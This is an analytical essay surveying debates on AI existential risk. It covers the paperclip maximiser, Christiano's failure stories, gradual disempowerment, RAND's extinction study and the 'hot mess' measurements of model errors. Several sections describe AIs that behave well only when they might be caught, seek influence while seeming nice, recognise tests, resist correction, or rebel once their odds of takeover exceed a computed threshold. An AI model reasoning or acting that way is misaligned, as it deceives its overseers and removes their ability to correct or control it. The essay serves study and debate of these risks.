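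The most developed reply to the imitation argument is *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He agrees that today's language models are not ruthless, and for the reason the critics give. But he thinks an AI that can found and run companies for years, or invent new sciences, must have some way of finding the rare actions that work, and he sees only two. One is to copy what a skilled human would do. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has a goal for how the future should turn out and searches for actions that achieve it. He argues that consequentialist algorithms are ruthless unless someone makes a deliberate effort to prevent it. For example, if they are told that lying is bad, they learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest.

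Byrnes then argues that if language models go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence in another way. If somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, they will do it by making the models consequentialists. He expects the first case but thinks the outcome is the same in both.

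To explain why imitation must reach a limit, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and industry with no outside help, but he thinks the models could not. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would pile up. In his view, only testing whether ideas lead to wanted results would work for centuries, and the influence of the original human text would fade as that testing went on.

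One commenter under the post objects that humans passed the test in the box even though social instincts restrain their consequentialism. If a model has picked up something like those instincts by imitation, it might keep them while it learns to invent. Byrnes answers that models are much better at copying what people know at a given moment than at copying how people learn. A model that watched a thousand students struggle with a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics and the students' usual mistakes, but not how to work out an unfamiliar subject.

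Events since February have made the dilemma harder to settle. By August, Heylighen was describing AI's results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures as impressive, so models can get beyond their training text in some fields. That counts against a low ceiling on language models. But the second phase of training works best in fields like mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If that phase produced the results, Byrnes could say that developers have started on the other half of his dilemma. It is still unclear whether this training makes a model less human in character or only adds skills.

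Byrnes divides people who worry about AI into two groups. He says the larger group puts the chance of extinction between 5% and 50%, and treats a ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical, or as something that careless programmers or a race between companies might produce. Only the smaller, more pessimistic group expects one by default. He calls this division a caricature, but if it is even roughly right, most people who worry about AI do not have the paperclip maximiser in mind.

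### Humanlike machines can still fight

In their AI Frontiers essay, Salib and his co-author expect humans and AIs to compete for scarce resources, and they worry that this could lead to violence even if the AIs have no alien goals. People are reasonably well aligned with one another, yet they commit crimes and start wars because they compete for such resources. Humans and AIs will each have reasons to cooperate and reasons to use force, and each side's choice will depend on what it thinks the other is about to do. An AI with ordinary aims might attack because it expected people to attack first.

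Better training would not remove this danger, because it comes from the situation rather than the machine's goals. The essay proposes giving sufficiently capable AIs some basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and bring certain kinds of lawsuit. The reasoning is presumably that an AI that can trade and own things has something to lose by fighting. On the baseline view, the proposal looks reckless, because a paperclip maximiser would break its contracts once they no longer served its goal, and its property would help it prepare to do so. The two pictures therefore lead to nearly opposite advice about whether to let AIs own property.

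### Whether development weeds out fanatics

Another argument is based on which systems would survive development, rather than on human text. Training keeps whatever works and discards the rest, and developers withdraw a system that does visible harm. This puts a machine that would sacrifice everything to one goal at a disadvantage, because it gets the enormous reward for taking over the world only if it wins, and developers delete it if it tries and fails.

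Suppose a maximiser expects obedience to be worth 10 units of its goal and a successful takeover to be worth a billion. If it compares only those two numbers, it should rebel once its chance of success exceeds one in a hundred million. Nearly all such rebellions would fail. A system with more modest aims would never rebel and would put its effort into its job instead of plotting, so developers would keep it and build on it. Over many generations of systems, the maximisers should disappear.

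The selection argument has some force, at least while AIs are too weak to win, because a maximiser that waits for better odds may be replaced first. If its chance of success is one in a million today and might be one in two in five years, a clever maximiser has good reason to wait, but only if it will still be around then with the same goal. Developers replace their models often, and a maximiser that learns its successor will have a different goal must either act now or lose its chance for good.

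But selection can only remove behaviour that somebody notices. A system that behaves well whenever it might be caught survives every round, and this is more than a logical possibility because, as Christiano points out, models can recognise a test. Proponents answer that training should produce a plain aversion to mass killing, which is simpler than an aversion with an exception for cases where victory is certain. That is plausible for a system made of habits, but a system that plans does not need to store the exception, because it can work it out from its goal when the time comes. The argument also assumes that AI spends a long time being strong enough to do harm but too weak to take over, and that the people doing the selecting punish harm, whereas an army training an AI for conquest would reward it.

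### Weak pseudo-agents

Grace asks what "having a goal" means. One precise meaning is utility maximisation, the paperclip machine's rule of always taking the action with the highest expected score. She points out that nothing physical can fully do this, because the calculation is too large. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, which includes humans.

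Pseudo-agents differ in degree. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is a little further along, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire is much further along. Grace's weak pseudo-agents are systems that make an outcome much more likely but act even less like maximisers than people do. They do not look for strange new ways to get the outcome or rebuild themselves to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules of the form "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without having anything in it that would lead it to consider improving itself.

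Grace also doubts that the market will push systems all the way to being maximisers. Buyers want a machine that can pursue an objective on its own, which favours some agency. But if maximisers are as hard to use safely as the defenders say, they will cause smaller, expensive surprises long before they cause a large one, and customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on a level of agency that gets users most of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits to them. She adds that this is probably more agency than is good for society, since some of the side effects fall on other people.

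Some theorists expect weak pseudo-agents to turn themselves into stronger ones. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them consistent. Grace gives the counterexample of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Now it prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such repairs are less common than ones that help, but they show that an agent with inconsistent preferences may not turn itself into a maximiser.

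Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that the gaps Grace finds have either been filled elsewhere or disappear if the case is stated slightly differently. For instance, the case can be based on how hard the task is instead of on utility maximisation. A robot can tidy a house using only familiar methods, but a system that reliably does something all of humanity has failed to do must by definition have found a method nobody knew. Competition similarly pushes systems towards new methods on easier tasks. A trading program may begin with well-known strategies, but they stop making money once its rivals use them.

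This answer seriously weakens the claim that weak pseudo-agents will be enough for everything people want, but it gives less support to the claim that the strong ones will be dangerous. A new proof of an old conjecture, for example, is a new method that takes nothing from anyone. Defenders must also argue that many of the new routes to difficult objectives involve gaining resources or manipulating people, and that nobody knows how to make a system avoid those routes in particular.

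MIRI replies that developers are heading for the strong end on purpose. *The Problem* says that the leading companies are explicitly trying to produce goal-oriented behaviour. It adds that people who found ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also tended to find it bad at long projects, and that both observations describe the same fact. If so, the mildness of the early chatbots reflected what they could not yet do. MIRI's example is o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which planned more than its predecessors and was also more tenacious. Grace's argument about the market conflicts with this less than it may seem to. She asks how much agency customers will want. That amount has clearly been rising, but a system can persist for days at a task its user gave it and still have no interest in anything beyond that task. Grace makes a related point about time, which is that someone who cares only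 about winning their current chess game has no reason to invest in becoming richer.

### Amodei against the single-minded machine

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He takes the dangers seriously enough to call for legislation, but he rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. As he describes the argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns that gaining power is a good idea in general and applies the lesson to the real world. Amodei says that this mistakes a "vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his experience, it is very hard to predict from first principles how a model will generalise.

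His main complaint is about the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically far more complex. Models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they first learn from, and later training seems to select among these more than it gives them a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that it does not have to work out every step from the goal alone.

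The passage annoyed defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's response. Yudkowsky says that theorists talked about a machine with one goal only because it is easier to explain, and that a superintelligence pursuing both paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same results.

The division of 100 units from the previous section shows what is right about this. A machine with a hundred equally weighted goals, each with logarithmic returns, spends one unit on each. If human welfare is one of those goals, people get one unit. Otherwise they get nothing, as they would from a machine whose only goal was paperclips. How people fare depends on whether their welfare is included and on what terms, and we can't learn either by counting the goals.

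But Amodei was also saying where the items come from, not just how many there are. A list copied from human characters is much more likely to include people than one drawn at random. Defenders can respond that this may still be unlikely if humane goals were a tiny fraction of the possibilities to begin with. The arithmetic is correct, but whether it describes language models depends on how well they copy human characters, which is the question about faces again.

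The sum of weighted goals also does not account for Amodei's other point, that training can shape how a model acts. A machine that refuses to use certain means is doing more than adding up outcomes. Mowshowitz replies that an agent trying to be virtuous would also conclude that it is good to grow more powerful, as would most agents that follow rules. He expects psychological complexity to fall away as AI advances, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations, and says the same happens to people who become very advanced in some field. The comparison does not establish much, because a chess grandmaster can drop beginners' habits at the board without becoming ruthless towards his family. Mowshowitz would need to show that restraint towards people is a limitation that AI will outgrow, since it may instead be part of what the system is trying to do.

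Amodei reaches a conclusion close to that of the people he criticises. He accepts that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, and that some of the strange behaviour training produces will be both persistent and destructive. He calls misalignment a real risk, though he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. His examples are odder than a badly chosen goal. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, and rebel itself. It might decide that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It might want power because it has taken on the personality of someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind. Most of these models would resist correction as strongly as the paperclip maximiser, so people would still need a defence against a determined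 opponent. But to prevent such behaviour in training, developers would have to study which characters a model learns and what makes it adopt one, and the paperclip story covers neither.

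## The case for studying many routes to catastrophe

Amodei's examples are stranger than the paperclip maximiser, but in each a machine still turns against people. Other researchers think AI could instead ruin humanity's prospects through a war, a coup, competition between companies or a run of smaller disasters, and in some of these cases every machine might be doing what its owners told it to. They seldom deny that a misaligned optimiser is possible, but they think it is one route among several and that the world could be on more than one at once.

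### Sorting the scenarios

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that public debate clusters around mild risks such as unemployment at one extreme and the paperclip maximiser at the other. They looked for risks between and beyond these extremes, and found several dozen ways AI could kill everyone or end civilisation.

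They sort these scenarios on a grid. The rows are eight stages of AI, running from narrow systems that are good at one kind of task, through a "young" AI slightly above human ability that still has to fight for its survival, to a mature one that rules the Earth or the galaxy. The columns are ten kinds of cause, including human error, terrorism, company owners who gamble for profit, and rivals caught in an arms race. The stage suggests how long people have to prepare, and the cause shows whom to watch. The paperclip maximiser fills one of the eighty boxes. Many boxes are empty, but others contain a mistaken order to an army of robots, a super-addictive drug, and a world that succumbs to an unrelated disaster because nobody built the AI that could have prevented it.

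A grid like this helps researchers find neglected cases, such as the risks Turchin and Denkenberger call "orphaned", which someone once described but researchers no longer discuss, perhaps because other risks became more fashionable. The paperclip maximiser fills one box in eighty, but that doesn't measure its share of the danger. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to future work, and the number of boxes depends on how finely they divide the subject, which was also Thorstad's objection to counting states. They also compare the other scenarios with a traditional timeline from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which one AI begins to improve itself, outgrows its rivals and takes over the world.

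The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sorts the risks into four categories, taken from a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The first is malicious use, in which people use powerful AI to create pandemics or for propaganda, censorship and surveillance, or release it to pursue harmful goals on its own. The other three are a race in which companies or countries cut corners, accidents inside the organisations that develop AI, and rogue AIs that escape human control. The misaligned optimiser falls into the last category.

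Anyone who accepts such a list still has to decide what to work on. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein, in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, proposes four tests:

- How likely are the events that lead to the harm?
- How severe would the harm be?
- Would it damage the institutions that people need for dealing with later risks?
- Does the person choosing have skills or resources that give unusual leverage over this risk?

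He does not expect people to agree on how severe each risk is, because they have different values. He thinks things will go better if different groups work on different risks.

The test about later risks can change the ranking a good deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that AI badly damages a country's institutions in the next decade. The damage is not an existential catastrophe, but it raises the chance of one later from 5% to 15%. The overall chance of existential catastrophe is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%, and preventing the damage would reduce it to 5%. A ranking limited to events that could end civilisation would leave this damage out.

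Sohl-Dickstein thinks a misaligned superintelligence is unlikely but could do very severe harm. He warns against treating the possible AI problems on his list as competing forecasts. He expects AI to have many profound effects "all at once", including several of those problems.

### Getting what we measure

The best-known alternative to the paperclip story comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which tells two stories of failure. Christiano says failure will probably not look like the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

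One route to catastrophe arises because some goals are harder to measure than others. A political campaign can learn by trial and error which messages will make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick result would settle that. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps people more with goals they can measure easily over short periods than with goals they cannot.

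Suppose a police force asks an AI to reduce reported burglaries. A unit of effort spent on patrols prevents one burglary, which removes one report. A unit spent on making the report form longer and more tedious prevents no burglaries but removes three reports. The AI might miss the second option if it searches only briefly, but a thorough search will find it, and the AI will then put all its effort into the form.

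Nobody in Christiano's story wants this to happen. Companies use AI to raise profits, and end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors try to do some good with their money, but their advisers only make them feel that they have. For a while people notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it with a better one. But as society becomes too complicated for them to follow, they have to give that job to AI too, and judge that AI by some easy measure as well.

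The point of no return comes when millions of systems already pursuing their simple goals oppose large attempts at repair. Christiano doubts that people would agree on when this had happened. They really would be getting richer for a time, and educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Sohl-Dickstein has a related worry that parts of society work only because people pursue their official targets inefficiently. For example, American presidential candidates need 270 electoral votes. If campaigns become much better at winning just those votes, they will favour candidates who lie and sabotage their rivals' good policies. AI will make many such targets easier to hit, so he expects institutions that depend on some inefficiency to break at around the same time.

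This is goal misspecification spread across a whole society. None of the systems has to be able to take over, and each does roughly what its owner set it to do. They might also check one another. If an AI chief executive lets a factory poison the air, an AI journalist will pursue the story and an AI policymaker will push for a new rule. These checks should work as long as the readers and voters are people who can understand what is going on and whose opinions count. If AIs came to control the media and the government as well, they could decide among themselves how much pollution to allow.

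### Many systems that fail together

In Christiano's other story, training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. Influence-seeking systems would score well, since doing a job well is a good way to get more influence. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

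His reason for expecting this is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and comparatively few amount to what its developers intended. His reason against is that training changes a system gradually, so it may learn roughly the right aims before it is clever enough to fake them. He compares efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system, and says they work only while the suppressor can outthink the influence-seekers.

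At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people handle these small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the position they would hold after a crash than from continuing to behave well.

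Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which creates conditions that other systems weren't trained for, so they fail too, and frightened people add to the confusion. The catastrophe could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

In this story, the catastrophe comes from many optimisers with goals their makers didn't want, rather than from a lone superintelligence, and it doesn't require a sudden leap in capability. Christiano says his expectations move closer to the stereotype if AI improves fast enough, because the same problems would then occur inside a single laboratory.

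In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that even two such broad stories might miss most of the danger. He suggested that AI-powered persuasion might leave everyone effectively insane, or that groups of people might settle the universe with their AIs' help and build utopias that are really terrible. A country might also let its AI-run companies merge for efficiency, until one AI controlled the whole economy and turned on everybody else. Christiano replied that some of these were separate problems, since he was describing only what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. Dai also worried that a reader would remember one vivid story and come to think of it as the main or only danger. Turchin and Denkenberger say much the same has happened with the paperclip maximiser.

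### A weakened society and a modest shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, as in the paperclip maximiser scenario. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, which builds up from greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor.

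Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Civilisation has survived all this. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust what they are told cannot agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

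Criminals, governments and companies all contribute to this, and none of them intends the result. The point of no return comes when society has lost so much of its ability to recover that a shock it would once have survived is enough to bring it down. People would have trouble recognising that moment, so Kasirzadeh wants monitoring for early warning signs and computer simulations to test the idea. Her scenario shows the order in which things might fail, but it gives less reason to expect that they would fail so completely.

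Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes the mechanism in more detail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be no paperclip maximiser or similar insatiable agent. He also assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow. He then claims that AI will do several kinds of harm, that together these will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

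Most of the argument depends on the claim that different harms interact. Suppose a country can repair ten units of damage a year. It could fully repair eight units from cyberattacks alone, or seven from disinformation alone. If both happen in the same year, they do fifteen units of damage, and five are left unrepaired. If unrepaired damage also reduces what the country can repair the next year, the gap between damage and repair grows.

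Bales suggests four ways AI could reduce that capacity. Responding to one harm may use up the money and staff needed for another, as Covid did in Britain's hospitals. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest and lead ambitious people who cannot get into the elite to try to overthrow it. The rich may fail to act because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the worst harms. And disinformation may stop people agreeing on what the problem is.

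He compares his method to NASA's mission planning, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to prepare for, without having to prove that any of them will happen. For the same reason, he leaves out most developments that could reduce the risk. For example, AI might help defend computer systems more than it helps attack them, or a frightening accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. His paper therefore gives a reason to investigate polycrises, but no estimate of how likely one is.

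### Handing over control a little at a time

One outcome Bales considers is that AIs end up making most of the decisions that shape society, although nobody chose this. This is usually called gradual disempowerment, a name that comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers. Once AI can do all that work, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if everyone can still vote.

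The actors here are competing organisations. A company that keeps its human managers will lose to one whose AI managers are cheaper and faster. The same goes for armies and government departments. Sohl-Dickstein imagines AIs negotiating trade agreements with other AIs, recommending criminal sentences, and selecting the political candidates most likely to win, then advising them on what to say.

In Christiano's story about measurement, things go wrong because institutions pursue bad targets. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI served its own organisation faithfully. Bales points out that AIs competing on behalf of narrow groups might enrich a few people at everyone else's expense, or use up resources in wars that leave even those few worse off.

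In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the point of no return by comparing AIs to 100 billion employees who have been delegated all the work. By then, people have no other way to get the work done, the employees are collectively much more powerful than humans, and almost all of those "doing anything in the world" do not want anyone to reverse the change.

Sohl-Dickstein is unsure whether such a world would be a dystopia. He thinks it could be good for humanity in many ways, though he would be sorry to see people become passengers. Anyone who calls it an existential catastrophe therefore needs a further argument. They could argue that governing ourselves is a large part of what makes the future worth having, or that good treatment will not last once people cannot insist on it.

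### Machines that do what people tell them

Joe Carlsmith, whose work on power-seeking AI is a starting point for many researchers, describes dangerous systems as having advanced capability, making and carrying out plans, and understanding what gaining power would allow them to do. But a system doesn't need all three properties to be dangerous if people are directing it. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without having any goals, because the people behind it had done the planning. A government or a small group could supply the strategy and use AI for the parts that exceed human skill. A catastrophe caused this way could come sooner than an AI takeover, since it wouldn't require machines that plan well by themselves.

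The people and their machine together arguably have all three properties, and so still fit Carlsmith's threat model, but they are a different kind of opponent from an AI acting alone. They have to communicate with their systems, they can direct only so many at once, and the police can arrest them.

A seizure of power is perhaps the clearest example. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on the Windows on Theory blog in July 2026, expresses particular concern about concentration of power. Would-be dictators have always needed officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse. AI officials would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its political opponents. The laws that limit governments do not account for mass surveillance by AI, and in the United States the legislature and the courts have been much slower to adapt to AI than the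 executive. A few people may also have access to much better models than everyone else.

The essay's author worries less about AI creating a permanent underclass by making human labour worthless than about the loss of democracy, because the author thinks voters in economic pain will force the government to respond as long as a country remains democratic. Sohl-Dickstein adds that AI could monitor every message, camera and microphone in a society, letting whoever controlled it see an opposition movement as it formed. The point of no return comes when the rulers no longer depend on anybody who could refuse to obey.

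War is another example. Sohl-Dickstein points out that people may accept a war more easily when their country invades with robots and loses none of its own citizens, and that nobody may be able to prove whose drones carried out an attack. The Windows on Theory essay suggests that nuclear powers might expect AI to produce defences against their weapons, and be tempted to use the weapons before it does. In that case, the point of no return would be the decision to strike.

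### What it would take to kill everyone

*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, September 2026), an Associated Press survey of the best-known scenarios, reports that many AI researchers see the danger less in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than in people using AI to wipe out their adversaries. It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, who calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the leading laboratories recruit.

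Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) then covers runaway AI, which it illustrates with the popular reading of the paperclip maximiser. It also uses the example to illustrate a false utopia, which was a separate failure in Bostrom's paper. The last scenario comes from Amodei, who warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within months. He put the possible damage in the billions of dollars, which is far from an existential catastrophe unless it sets off something else.

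Much of the survey draws on a 2025 report from RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

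The team concluded that human extinction would be very hard to cause, but not impossible. It thinks that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. A pandemic is a more plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to reach the communities that isolated themselves as well. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, though a deliberate and secret effort to release much more powerful greenhouse gases might.

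Vermeer thinks none of this could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep going after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

If that is right, it counts against some of the other routes as paths to extinction. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, for example, nobody is hunting down the survivors. An AI with all four of RAND's capabilities would look much like the baseline's determined opponent, though the paperclip maximiser does not aim at extinction and kills people in pursuit of another goal. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people have lost control they will probably not get it back, so an AI would have billions of years to finish whatever it was doing. On this view, gaining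 control is the hard part, and what happens to scattered survivors depends on the AI's goals.

RAND also asked only about human extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe. The team did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, however bad, if some people survived. A permanent dictatorship would not count either, because almost everyone might still be alive.

### Looking back from a bad 2030

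The Windows on Theory essay asks its readers to imagine that in the next decade or so the arrival of advanced AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and then to work out how it happened. It groups the answers into five families, which can overlap. They are catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, a few people seizing power, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess". In a hot mess no single cause is to blame and many factors combine, somewhat as they did before the First World War. The author guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be of this kind. (Sohl-Dickstein uses the same phrase for something else, the erratic behaviour of an individual AI.)

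The essay gives one possible sequence. People blame AI for heavy job losses, and public opinion turns against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts all new models to AI laboratories and national security work. Rumours spread about what these models can do, helped by one or two cases in which a misaligned model acted in the outside world without permission. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

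Misaligned AI appears in this sequence, but only as something that frightens people.

Like any detailed story, the sequence is unlikely to happen exactly as described. If it has eight steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 6%. Christiano admits that his own stories are unlikely too, as any precise vision of catastrophe must be. The total risk also depends on how many other sequences end as badly, and nobody knows how to count them. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the story of Sable in the same way, as one example of the many paths to catastrophe. The defence is sound in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of story to the other.

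### Whether an optimiser has to finish the job

One objection from people who favour the paperclip maximiser as the reference case is that many of these routes are not existential. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected than any earlier one, and gives the example of Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

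Her reply explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Covid reached nearly every country, but the world recovered. For an accumulative collapse to be existential, something must stop the survivors from ever rebuilding, and blackouts and riots don't do that by themselves. A war fought with much worse weapons than today's might prevent rebuilding, as might a power that stayed in control afterwards.

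The other objection is that the power in question would turn out to be a misaligned optimiser. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made this objection in the discussion under Christiano's post. He said the post misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world, when any effective army by then would be robotic. A Vox article had described the story about measurement as one in which humans merely become irrelevant. Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the ending clear. He expected a robot takeover soon after people lost the ability to steer society, perhaps within about a year.

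Shulman also doubted that the world could stay for long in the half-controlled state Christiano described. People with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one mixed outcome, in which AIs took over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stayed under human control.

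Christiano answered that he had written about the period when people could still have acted. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is too late, and the blame belongs to the point at which things got out of control. Similarly, if an old man falls on the stairs, breaks his hip and dies of pneumonia in hospital, a doctor who wanted to prevent similar deaths would try to prevent falls as well as treat pneumonia.

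Bales adds that the earlier harms can determine whether a takeover happens. Suppose an AI values obedience at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will rebel only if its chance of success is above 10%. In a healthy society the chance might be 1%, so it obeys. In a society that has given AIs most of the power and can no longer agree on what is happening, the chance might be 20%, so it rebels. The AI has the same goals in both cases, and they are much more modest than a paperclip maximiser's.

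The objection is therefore fairly strong against Christiano's stories and against one outcome of a polycrisis, though it puts the misaligned optimiser at the end of the story rather than the beginning. It is much weaker against a seizure of power by people. A small group with obedient armies and complete surveillance could keep everyone else out of power, and choose its own successors, without any machine having a goal its makers did not want.

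## Do AI systems fail by pursuing one wrong goal?

A paperclip maximiser would fail the same way every time, by making paperclips whatever job people gave it. People who use language models are more familiar with inconsistent failures, where a model gets something wrong and then, on a second try, gets it right or makes a different mistake. If inconsistent failures become more typical as AI improves, the misaligned optimiser is a poor forecast of how AI will fail, though it might still have other uses. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure whether failures become more or less consistent as AI improves.

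### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He calls behaviour coherent if it can be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. He thinks the usual fear of misaligned superintelligence assumes that a very intelligent machine will also be very coherent. Humans are a counterexample, because they are the most intelligent animals on the planet and they constantly change their aims and undermine their own plans.

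To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. One group ranked the list by intelligence and a separate group ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

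Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and acknowledged its weaknesses. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. A clever creature's behaviour may also look incoherent only because people cannot follow its plans. He also allowed that something could become less coherent and still get better at reaching its goals, if its ability grew fast enough. Suppose a small firm has 10 units of ability and puts 80% of them towards its aims, while a huge firm has 1,000 units and puts only 20% towards its aims. The small firm uses 8 units and the huge firm uses 200. An AI could likewise be incoherent and still win a conflict with people.

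### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The main measure is error incoherence, which is variance divided by error, or the share of the error that comes from answers varying between repeated tries. Suppose the right setting for a dial is 0, and four models each set it four times.

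| Settings chosen | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 1, 5 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model in the top row always errs in the same direction, as a paperclip maximiser would. The model below it is a hot mess. All its answers are wrong, but they err in different directions, so their average is correct.

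The same calculation works for computer code. When a program has to pass two tests, the split between bias and variance depends on which tests each attempt fails. If one attempt passes only the first test and another passes only the second, half of the error is bias and half is variance. If both attempts fail the same test, all of the error is bias.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

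Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models that were current in mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety, including some about being disconnected. In most tests, each model tried each question at least 30 times.

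The best-supported result is that, on every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about disconnection.

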